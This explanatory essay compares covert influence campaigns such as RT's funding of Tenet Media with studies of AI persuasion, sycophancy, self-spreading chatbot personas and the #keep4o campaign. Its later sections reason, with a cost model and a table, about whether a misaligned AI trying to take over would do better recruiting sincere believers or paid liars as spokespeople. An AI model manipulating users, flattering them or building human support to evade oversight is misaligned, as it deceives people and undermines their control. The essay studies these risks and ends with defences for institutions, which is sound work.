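In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to break the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024) alleges that RT secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that published political videos, and used false identities to direct it. Reporters identified the company as Tenet Media, founded by a Canadian couple, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan. Its six commentators included Tim Pool, Benny Johnson and Dave Rubin.

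Prosecutors allege that the founders knew where the money came from. In private messages, the two referred to their investors as "the Russians", the name they had used for RT when they produced content for it under an earlier contract. Prosecutors did not charge either of them, and Chen has called the allegations untrue.

According to the indictment, at least two of the commentators did not know the real source of the money. They were told it came from a European financier called Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. One of them insisted on evidence about him, and a founder forwarded a one-page profile with an invented career at a multinational bank. The commentator objected to the phrase "social justice" in the profile but eventually signed a contract for $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus. The other agreed to $100,000 per video. Johnson later said his lawyers had negotiated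 a standard deal with a "media startup" (Fortune, 2024). Pool and Rubin also said they had been deceived.

The deception gave RT access to people who might otherwise have refused. In 2022, when the founders still worked for RT, a producer told Donovan that many people had agreed to interviews but backed out when they heard the broadcaster's name, so the producer had stopped mentioning it. The two commentators also brought audiences of 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers.

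RT had no need to change the commentators' opinions. *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Russia accurately identified voices that were already pro-Russian or divisive and gave them more money. Maddy Crowell similarly writes in *The Battle for the American Mind* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that the commentators received huge sums for the kind of content they were already making.

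The arrangement gave RT limited control over the commentators. In February 2024, prosecutors say, Afanasyeva complained under a false name that two of them were not sharing the company's videos and that a third had shared only one that week. Chen replied that their contracts did not require them to share the videos. Afanasyeva then repeated the request under a second false name.

Afanasyeva had much more control over the company's own channels because she could work through the founders. She supplied about 841 video clips, which the staff routinely posted. When a producer objected that a clip of an American commentator admiring a Russian grocery store felt like "overt shilling", the founders had it posted anyway. RT could sometimes influence the commentators through the founders too. After a terrorist attack in Moscow that Islamic State had claimed, Afanasyeva asked for a video that pointed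 to Ukraine and the United States. Chen reported the next day that one commentator was happy to cover it. Prosecutors do not allege that the commentator knew who had made the request.

About $8.7 million of RT's money went to the production companies of three commentators. Tenet Media's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, so RT paid roughly 60 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms. Nobody has shown how many viewers changed their minds. Bridgman and colleagues found no evidence that Tenet Media or its commentators had influenced Canadian politicians.

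After the indictment, YouTube removed the channel, and the founders lost their right to work in the United States and left. By December 2025, the commentators who said they had been deceived had faced few professional consequences and had larger audiences than before, according to The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet*. That month the US government let Chen and Donovan return. Chen now presents herself as a victim of political persecution and says the videos came only from the creators' "sincerely held beliefs". The two defendants were still at large at the end of 2025, and no court has tested the allegations. In June 2026, Columbia Journalism Review described the case as open "but in paralysis".

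### Sincere about the message, ignorant of the sponsor

In the CIA's usage, "unwitting" people did not know about the agency's role, which is a separate matter from whether they believed what they said. Gloria Steinem, later a leading feminist, knew about the CIA's role when she helped to oppose a Soviet-sponsored youth festival in Vienna in 1959, and she supported the effort enthusiastically. She later said she would do it again. Witting students like her concealed who was paying but could fully believe what they said about Communism. An unwitting student who spoke against segregation was right about segregation, though mistaken about who had paid for the trip.

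Most of the unwitting people in both cases were therefore deliberately misled about the sponsor, rather than self-deceived. A few may have had reason to suspect something and a motive not to look further. Radical students outside the association's leadership worked out from its annual reports that it must be taking government money, and $100,000 per video is a surprising offer from an unknown investor. But one commentator asked for evidence and received a fake profile, and there is no record of what any of them privately thought.

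These cases show what organisers chose but not how persuasive the speakers were, because nobody compared how audiences responded to witting and unwitting ones. The organisers also had good reasons to keep people ignorant that were unrelated to hiding the signs of a lie. Some recruits would have refused if they had known, people who don't know a secret can't leak it, and those later accused can honestly deny it. An organiser could prefer unwitting spokespeople for these reasons even if a knowing liar would have persuaded just as many listeners.

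Neither organiser relied only on unwitting people. The CIA worked through the association's witting officers and, if prosecutors are right, RT worked through Tenet's founders, because someone had to pass on instructions and explain away the money. These insiders gave the organisers most of their control, but they could also expose the programmes. Sherburne knew enough to expose the CIA's, and he started to talk once he no longer believed in it.

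## How people come to speak for AI systems

The CIA and RT looked for people who already held useful opinions and gave them money. AI systems talk with their users one at a time, sometimes for months, so they might also change what those users believe. An assistant can influence people while it helps them write, and a chatbot can agree with them or persuade them through argument. Some users become so attached to a chatbot that they campaign for it. None of the evidence shows that an AI system set out to recruit anyone. In most of the experiments, researchers told the model which side to take.

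### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest used an editor in which the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set up GPT-3 to argue that social media is good for society in one group's editor and bad for society in the other's, without telling the writers.

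People who had the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a standardised effect of 0.22. The negative assistant moved opinions the other way by 0.19. The two assistant groups therefore ended up about 0.41 apart, more than the 0.26 between the factual beliefs of the two sides at the debating tournaments. But the debaters, unlike these writers, could win money for accuracy.

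Laziness explains some of the change in what people wrote, since those who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and it still affected the posts of those who spent four to six minutes writing. Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

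The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues could not show whether writing contributed to the change of opinion, because it had no group that only read the assistant's arguments. Reading them might have been enough.

### Whether writing adds anything to reading

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues made that comparison in one of two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list.

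Seeing arguments while writing therefore seems to change people's minds more than reading them first, but it isn't clear why. Everyone in the experiment wrote an essay, so writing alone cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that a list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears at the cursor just when the writer is looking for something to say. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions shifted too. This group probably included many people who disagreed with the assistant, which makes their shift more impressive.

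Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They showed 19 people a replay of their own writing session with a slanted AI assistant and asked what they had been thinking at each step. Typically, a suggestion appeared while the writer was still working out the next point, and the writer dropped that thought to judge the suggestion. Most accepted whatever they broadly agreed with. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another took the polished sentences as a sign of expertise and said, "that's why I kinda started believing in it". All the participants felt in control because they could delete the text.

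Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that people would write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. The assistant often seems to provide the topic while the writer comes up with the words. This resembles King and Janis's finding that students who improvised a talk changed their views more than students who read one aloud. It also fits Mercier and Sperber's account, because a one-sided supply of ideas changed people's opinions without any offer of a reward for persuading anyone.

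Warning people about the assistant's bias has not helped so far. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them before they started writing and told others about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work because similar warnings reduce belief in misinformation.

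People who get a warning learn that some arguments are missing, but not which ones. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case worked better than a warning in the motorcycle lawsuit, and it might also help people who write with a slanted assistant.

Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, and neither used AI as a topic. An assistant that favoured, say, weaker regulation of AI companies would probably influence its users in the same way, but this is an inference from experiments on other topics.

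### How AI-assisted writers come across

An AI assistant can also make people sound more certain than they are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. A model then wrote a second paragraph from each writer's notes, full text or rating of the issue, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped to write.

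On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when they had used AI. The writers had approved the AI-assisted paragraphs. They changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Warning another group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more.

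People whose own writing sounded hesitant gained the most, with those near the bottom of the range for apparent confidence gaining 18.3 points and those near the top only 2.6. In a further study, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted the writer more. How confident someone sounds in writing therefore no longer depends much on how confident they are, which should help people who knowingly lie at least as much as those who believe what they write.

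AI assistance does not always make writers more opinionated. In a smaller experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none. Röttger and colleagues gave their models the writer's opinion to start from, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. But in the same 2026 paper, models asked only to correct the grammar of existing essays on self-driving cars also changed the arguments, and the essays moved toward supporting the cars, though this does not show that the models wanted that change.

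### Chatbots that agree with their users

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while conversations with one that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but considered the one that challenged them highly biased.

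The researchers also separated an agreeable chatbot's praise and validation from the facts it presents to support the user's side. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts were what made people more certain. The chatbot thus affected its users much as 15 minutes of preparation affected the debaters, who came up with their own one-sided arguments.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in personal disputes. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. Only this added trust would directly help someone who wanted people to speak up for AI, because the added conviction makes users more confident advocates for whatever they already believed.

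Ordinary conversations also contain much persuasion, by a broad definition. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of conversations on topics such as politics, marketing and mental health in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which any useful explanation is likely to contain. In conversations about mental health, though, 53% of the AI replies used encouragement. Because the users were simulated, these figures don't show whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

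### Assistants that were always wrong

Chatbots can also talk people into new beliefs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser in short text conversations. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

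The assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth puzzle, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants ended up with the assistant's answer.

| Fifth puzzle | Correct answers shown? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
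|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). With feedback, people learned to distrust an assistant that had often been wrong, but they were more likely to be misled in the fifth conversation by one that had been reliable. In the third row, participants had been 95% confident in a correct answer on average, and two-thirds of those with a previously reliable assistant gave up that answer.

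A person who leaves such a conversation believing the wrong answer is misinformed in the sense used here. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct, but people without feedback had little chance to find out how often it was wrong. Even those who found out could not tell why. In the first experiment, participants whose assistant was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. In real life, a user in that position might defend a misleading system as honest but fallible.

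Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success. When the assistant flattered the person in its first message, the odds that they would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. If half of people agreed without flattery, that would correspond to about 71% agreeing with it. No other opening tactic predicted success. However, the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed friendly, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. Flattery is also not essential. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles, and people still ended up with the answer GPT-5 was assigned 83% of the time.

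Puzzles probably exaggerate how easily people change their minds, because most people have no stake in whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "social media make people stupid", and asked for their opinion after each message. About half moved by only 4 points out of 100 on average. The others moved by an average of 44 points, mostly at the start, and then drifted partly back. If the drift continues after the conversation, a survey taken straight afterwards will overstate how many people a chatbot lastingly persuades.

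The experiments show that chatbots can give people sincere false beliefs, which is only the first step toward turning those people into advocates. None of the participants had to defend their new belief to anyone else.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users have campaigned for a particular AI system without any researcher or organiser asking them to. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT with little notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

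In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the campaign. Some users had built the model into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice between models helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts come only from people who chose to write in public, and their reasons may not be typical of everyone who missed the model.

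People can sincerely advocate for an AI system for many of these reasons without being self-deceived or misinformed. A novelist who says that GPT-4o wrote better dialogue, or a lonely person who says that it helped them through a bad year, knows more about that than an outside critic does. Customers also commonly object when a company withdraws something they pay for.

Claims about an AI system's feelings are harder to judge. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could have experiences, and a person can reasonably want companies to be careful while the question is open. But the system's own statements are weak evidence, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any.

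The campaign also doesn't show that GPT-4o tried to protect itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such training favours replies that people like, and a model that people like will have defenders when its maker tries to retire it, even if the model has no goal of gaining them. How much flattery contributed to the campaign is unknown, because users who enjoyed GPT-4o's style were also the most likely to keep using it.

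### Personas and the users who spread their messages

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes a more unusual kind of advocacy. It draws on public posts by people who believed that a distinct character, or persona, had emerged in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of the cases seemed to begin that spring. Users posted manifestos from their personas, argued for AI rights and shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

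The essay collects cases, so it cannot show how common they are. Lopez looked for public posts, so the search would have missed a persona that never encouraged its user to post. Personas found this way will seem keen to spread even if most are not.

The same filter could make these personas spread without any plan or desire on the model's part. Suppose 1,000 users develop a persona and, by chance, ten of those personas suggest sharing a seed online. Other people can copy only the seeds they see. If the copies resemble the originals, the next group will contain far more personas that suggest sharing. The word "parasitic" in the title fits this process because the text spreads by getting people to copy it.

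It is also uncertain how many of these users were sincere advocates, because nobody asked them in confidence how likely they thought the claims were. Much of the text they posted appeared to come from the chatbots, and someone who pastes a manifesto may believe it, be curious about it, or be enjoying a shared fiction.

Those who did believe could have reached their belief in different ways, though their posts might look much the same. A user who believes a chatbot when it says it is conscious, having no particular reason to doubt it, is misinformed if the statement is false. Another user might see the same model deny being conscious in a new conversation and dismiss the denial because losing the companion would hurt, which would be closer to self-deception. A third might have thought carefully about machine consciousness and decided that the possibility deserves public attention.

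### Beliefs written into a prompt

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) tried giving beliefs to AI systems themselves. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, they added a "belief box" to the instructions of language-model agents. The box contained a statement and a number from 1 to 5 indicating how strongly the agent was supposed to believe it. One agent then tried to persuade another to change its judgement about professional ethics, such as whether an insurance seller had acted in bad faith.

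The persuading agent always argued for the same side, but the researchers varied the contents of its belief box. With all three models they tested, an agent with a strong belief in the side it argued for lowered the other agent's opposing belief more than an agent with a weak one. When the box contained the opposite belief, the agent was less persuasive if that belief was strong than if it was weak, except with Phi-4, where it was slightly more persuasive.

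Agents with an empty box, and so no belief, did not fit the pattern either. If belief itself helped, they should have performed between agents that weakly agreed with their case and agents that weakly disagreed. They did worse than both with the model Llama-3.3 and better than both with Phi-4.

An instruction to believe something is a poor substitute for human sincerity. It also tells the model to act certain, so the agent may simply write more forcefully, as a human liar could if given the same instruction. An agent that has to argue against the contents of its own box may do badly because the conflicting instructions confuse it. The agent had no face or voice that could reveal insincerity, and its audience was another copy of the same model, told to be very open-minded. Carro and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing sincerity by recording their debating models' answers before assigning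 them sides.

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers argued for randomly assigned answers to puzzles that everyone had first answered on their own. On the fifth puzzle, the advisers succeeded 50% of the time when arguing for their own original answer and 48% when arguing against it. The margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so believing an answer could still make advisers much more or less persuasive.

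Advisers who argued for a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it themselves and 26% if they had not. The pattern was reversed for advisers who argued for the right answer, who succeeded 56% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 74% if they had not. Perhaps people who have made a mistake know better how to talk someone else out of it.

The results for wrong answers roughly compare misinformed spokespeople with knowing liars, and the misinformed did better. But each of the four groups had only about 30 conversations, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Many of the original answers were probably little more than guesses, and some advisers may have changed their minds while building a case. Some advisers never argued for their assigned answer, and they almost always failed. If this was more common among those who knew the answer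 was wrong, the liars did worse partly because some of them didn't try to lie.

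## Whether a misaligned AI would gain more from believers than from liars

Several writers on AI risk expect a misaligned AI to need human help, at least at first. They have written much less about what the helpers would know or believe.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a huge number of AI systems coordinating against humanity, each about as capable as a skilled remote worker. People could still switch off the servers, so the systems would want property that officially belongs to a human. Karnofsky suggests that they could win allies through manipulation, deception, threats or "genuine promises" of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Someone who accepted such a promise would know they were working for the AIs. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky describes the helpers as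 "unwitting, or allied".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An AI might obtain human labour through payment, promises, coercion or persuasion, and the persuasion could involve deception or a moral or ideological appeal. His separate category of social influence, which includes lobbying and manipulating political debate, is closer to what a spokesperson does. He also writes that a misaligned system would have an incentive to appeal to people's concerns about the ethical treatment of AIs whether or not those concerns are legitimate, and he expects some will be. A person who argues for AI welfare could therefore be sincere, correct and useful to a misaligned system.

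In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an escaped AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, copies of Sable befriend isolated people, run social media personas through human proxies, influence lobbyists and bribe researchers. A bribed researcher knows that something improper is going on, but a lonely person with a new online friend may suspect nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. They do not offer the details of the story as predictions.

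Yudkowsky tested a related idea in 2002, in a thought experiment that The Spectator recounts in its review of the book. A person playing an imprisoned AI had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper, over online chat, to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the AI was supposed to be dangerous and had nothing to offer them, yet at least two of them released it. The result shows that a few people will help even when they know the risk. It is less relevant to advocacy, because the gatekeepers did not have to convince anyone else.

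*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, comes closest to addressing the question of spokespeople. It considers an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but would be too likely to be shut down if it tried to seize infrastructure. The essay argues that such an AI would do best to build broad human support first and pursue its own goals more directly later.

None of these works addresses whether believers or liars would serve an AI better, and nobody has run an experiment in which an AI recruits either. Any answer is an inference from research on human persuaders and from campaigns that people organised.

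### What a recruiter gains from believers

Believers need no acting ability, though acting matters less in writing. A misaligned AI would probably benefit more from the secrecy that believers make possible. Suppose that everyone who knows who is behind a campaign has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of talking each year, independently of the others. With ten such people, the chance that somebody talks is 40% within one year and 79% within three. With two, it is 10% and 26%. Each new liar therefore makes exposure more likely, while new believers have no secret to give away. A single confession can do a lot of damage, as Philip Sherburne's did to the CIA.

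Believers also recruit others in good faith. A liar who wants help must either admit the lie to recruits or deceive them, and those who are deceived become believers. A successful campaign will therefore tend to fill with sincere people even if liars started it. Each retelling also moves the audience further from the source. Cheng and colleagues found that overconfidence can spread from one person to a second and then to a third, which makes such a chain plausible, although nobody in their studies was trying to spread a claim.

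The biggest difference lies in who pays for the false belief. In the used-car model, a seller who avoids detection by believing (a gain of *dV*) also bears the cost of the false belief (*c*). A recruiter who induces the belief in someone else pays only the cost of convincing that person, *k*, and saves any fee, *w*, that a liar would have demanded. A believer is then the better choice whenever

*dV* + *w* > *k*

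In the earlier example, a seller working alone did better to lie, given a €1,000 sale, a 5% risk of detection and a false belief that costs €100. A recruiter who can convince the seller for €10 makes €990 from a believer, compared with €950 from a liar who works for nothing or €900 from one who wants €50. The false belief still costs €100, but only the seller bears that loss, like the child in Trivers's example of imposed self-deception.

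For an AI, *k* might be small. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, notes that these models produce persuasive text quickly and cheaply, and that they do not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving each other. If a model misleads a sincere person who then speaks in public, those consequences deter neither of them, because the model does not face them and the speaker is not lying.

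But the recruiter cannot ignore *c* completely. Someone who loses a job or a marriage over their faith in a chatbot has a reason to reconsider, and their friends have a reason to step in. Very strong belief can also put audiences off. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, also on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes delusions in which users come to believe that an AI is a person or a god. These users may be sincere, but few listeners would believe them.

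### Where believers fall short

Believing one's own case seems to make people only slightly more convincing. In Munich, self-persuasion added perhaps one or two points out of 100 to ratings, and among debaters it had almost no effect. The difference was larger in lie-detection experiments, where judges believed 61% of true statements and 52% of lies. Even if believers had that full nine-point advantage over liars, they would lose it by turning down or spoiling about 15% of their assignments, because 85% of 61 is 52.

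Believers could easily be unreliable, as the CIA found with its students and RT found with Tenet Media's commentators. A misaligned AI would have the same trouble whenever its instructions conflicted with its supporters' beliefs. A campaigner who sincerely thinks an AI system is gentle will probably refuse to help it threaten someone, and may turn against it for asking. A paid liar can argue for strict rules and then argue against them a few days later.

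Believers also tend to overclaim, because they do not know which of their claims are false. A liar who knows the facts can avoid anything the audience could check, while a believer may state the weakest point with complete confidence. Audiences can lose faith in a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong, as Tenney and colleagues found with witnesses.

Another problem is that people change their minds. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the people GPT-5 persuaded most had partly returned to their original views before the conversation ended. The researchers cite other work in which the effects of such conversations lasted for weeks, so people may not always revert quickly. But an advocate who has to speak for months will hear from many other people and chatbots, and any of them could undo the effect of the first conversation.

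Some tasks also require insiders who know the secret, as both covert campaigns did. An AI might need fewer of them because it could pass on many instructions itself, leaving fewer people who might confess. However, AI companies can keep records of what their systems write, and these would be harder to dismiss than a former insider's memory. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats staying hidden as a serious constraint because governments, companies and financial institutions are likely to have many ways of monitoring AI systems.

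### Whether misinformed people would serve as well

Trivers's theory explains why people might deceive themselves for their own benefit. A recruiter has no reason to care how a spokesperson came to believe a claim, unless it affects how well the spokesperson speaks or how long they keep believing it.

The best evidence that private confidence persuades comes from the Munich experiment and Soldà and colleagues' study, where random feedback left some people misinformed rather than self-deceived. The Munich follow-up came closer to testing self-deception and found no advantage in the ratings, although it was too small to rule one out. So there is no evidence that self-deceived people persuade better than misinformed ones. They might do worse if, as Pinker thinks, part of their mind still knows the truth and has to hide it.

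However, self-deception may last longer than simple misinformation. Misinformed people have no particular wish to be wrong, and in Jones, Wong and colleagues' experiments, seeing the right answers made people less willing to trust a misleading assistant. A self-deceived person has a motive to avoid such feedback or explain it away. The drawback for a recruiter is that this motive depends on the spokesperson's own needs, which can change. Someone who defends a chatbot because losing it would hurt may stop when they find other company.

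The easiest spokesperson to recruit is probably someone who already agrees, as the commentators at Tenet Media did. Such people may be right about the issue, like the students who spoke against segregation with CIA funding, rather than misinformed or self-deceived.

The table compares the three kinds of spokesperson from the recruiter's side. "Inference" marks entries that no experiment or documented case supports directly.

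| | Self-deceived spokesperson | Misinformed spokesperson | Knowing liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | Perhaps slightly better than a liar. Weak evidence: small or null effects in interviews and debates | Slightly better than an unpractised liar face to face. Moderate evidence: random feedback in two experiments | Close to a believer, especially in writing. Moderate evidence: many experiments on lie detection, few on persuasion |
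| Secrecy | Has no secret to reveal and a motive not to look for one. Inference | Has no secret to reveal but may start asking questions. Weak evidence: two covert campaigns | Can expose the whole arrangement. Moderate evidence: one well-documented confession |
| Control | Low, because they defend what they want to be true. Inference | Low, because they follow their own opinions. Weak evidence: two covert campaigns | High while money or loyalty lasts. Weak evidence: the same two campaigns |
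| Durability | Probably high. Weak evidence: advocates' bias survived most warnings and larger prizes | High if they cannot check the facts, lower if they can. Moderate evidence: puzzle experiments | Depends on pay, fear or commitment to the cause. Inference |

On balance, believers look like the better choice for public advocacy, mainly because they have no secret to reveal and suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. Their greater persuasiveness would add little. Liars look better for work that has to stay hidden, and they might be better at everything if the AI's demands kept changing. This judgement depends most on the entries for control, which are based on two government campaigns. An AI that could talk to each supporter every day might control believers better than RT or the CIA did.

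### Whether an AI would need human spokespeople

An AI that can persuade people directly may have little use for spokespeople. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' fourth experiment, people ended up 83% of the time with the answer GPT-5 argued for, whereas human advisers succeeded about half the time on the final puzzle. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 also changed opinions when it spoke aloud, though they tested this in only 24 conversations. It also persuaded people about real decisions they chose to discuss, such as whether to leave a job.

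The largest study of political persuasion by AI is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasiveness made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model, and both worked mainly by getting the model to present more information. The models that became more persuasive also made more false claims.

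These results suggest that an AI could lose much of its persuasiveness when a human speaks for it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model changed more minds than a short message written by the same model. A spokesperson who repeats an AI's talking points cannot answer objections with as many facts as the AI could, unless the AI is supplying the answers.

Putting a human name on an AI's argument may not help much either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by an AI. They told some participants that the author was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Most believed the label, but it didn't clearly affect how much they changed their minds. The policies had no obvious connection to AI, though. When an AI argues against its own regulation, its interest is obvious, and a human who seems to have no stake could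 be more credible. The American diplomats who defended the CIA's secrecy made a similar point about students and their government.

People can also offer personal experience, whereas an AI cannot truthfully say "I lost my job and this got me through it". Poungpeth and colleagues compared AI replies with popular Reddit comments and found an appeal to logic in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones. The human comments relied more on negative emotion and on testimony from people who were not experts. These counts do not show which techniques work.

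An AI may gain little by trying to sound authoritative. Moore and colleagues scored GPT-5's messages for appeals to authority and credibility, and people changed their minds less when it made more of these appeals. The same pattern appeared in 750 debates another team had collected. Nobody assigned the appeals at random, so GPT-5 may have used them more when an argument was already going badly.

The other advantages of human spokespeople come more from their position than from their sincerity. A well-known commentator brings an audience, and an official can vote or sign a contract. Some may also promote a system out of self-interest. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. He also expects strong pressure to use capable systems even when people know the risks. A company that profits from such a system would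 lobby for it even if no one deceived the lobbyists.

There are also good reasons to doubt that anyone, human or AI, can easily persuade the public. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than critics of propaganda assume. People compare a new claim with what they already believe and consider how far they can trust its source, so mass persuasion mostly works when it tells them what they were ready to accept. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American election campaigns with nine of their own and estimated the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in general elections to be zero.

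Jones and Bergen apply such doubts to AI. Language models may add little if they write no better than the best human persuaders, or if models working for opposite sides cancel each other out. More recent experiments weaken the first doubt, since people do change their minds when they talk to a capable model. But those people had agreed to take part, and researchers usually pay participants to finish the conversation, whereas voters can leave whenever they like. A model that persuades people in experiments may still be unable to get people who don't trust it to listen.

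If Mercier is right, sincere supporters would be useful more for the trust they already have than for any skill at persuasion, and only among people who know or follow them. It would also be easier for a recruiter to find existing believers and help them reach more people than to create new ones. RT appears to have worked this way. A few trusted people with influence over a particular decision would then be a greater danger than mass conversion.

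### How audiences and institutions can protect themselves

Audiences often ask whether a speaker really means what they say. This is hard to judge and not very informative. If half of all speakers are lying and listeners judge them as well as the participants in lie-detection experiments did, a speaker who seems honest is telling the truth 54% of the time. Even a perfect lie detector would not help against a campaign that used only believers, because all of them would pass. Three other checks do not depend on sincerity:

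- **Funding.** Asking the speaker who pays is not enough, because the sponsor may have deceived the speaker too. Institutions need records that come from the payer, such as bank details or entries in a public register, and should follow the money past the first company they find.
- **Authorship.** Readers judged people more confident when an AI had helped them write, so a firm tone says little about the person who signed. If a regulator receives 500 letters with the same three arguments, it has three arguments to assess, and perhaps one author. The number of letters still shows how many people were willing to sign.
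- **Evidence.** Users can testify that a chatbot helped them, and they are the best witnesses to that. They have no special knowledge of whether it is safe or conscious. Institutions should put those questions to people who can examine the system.

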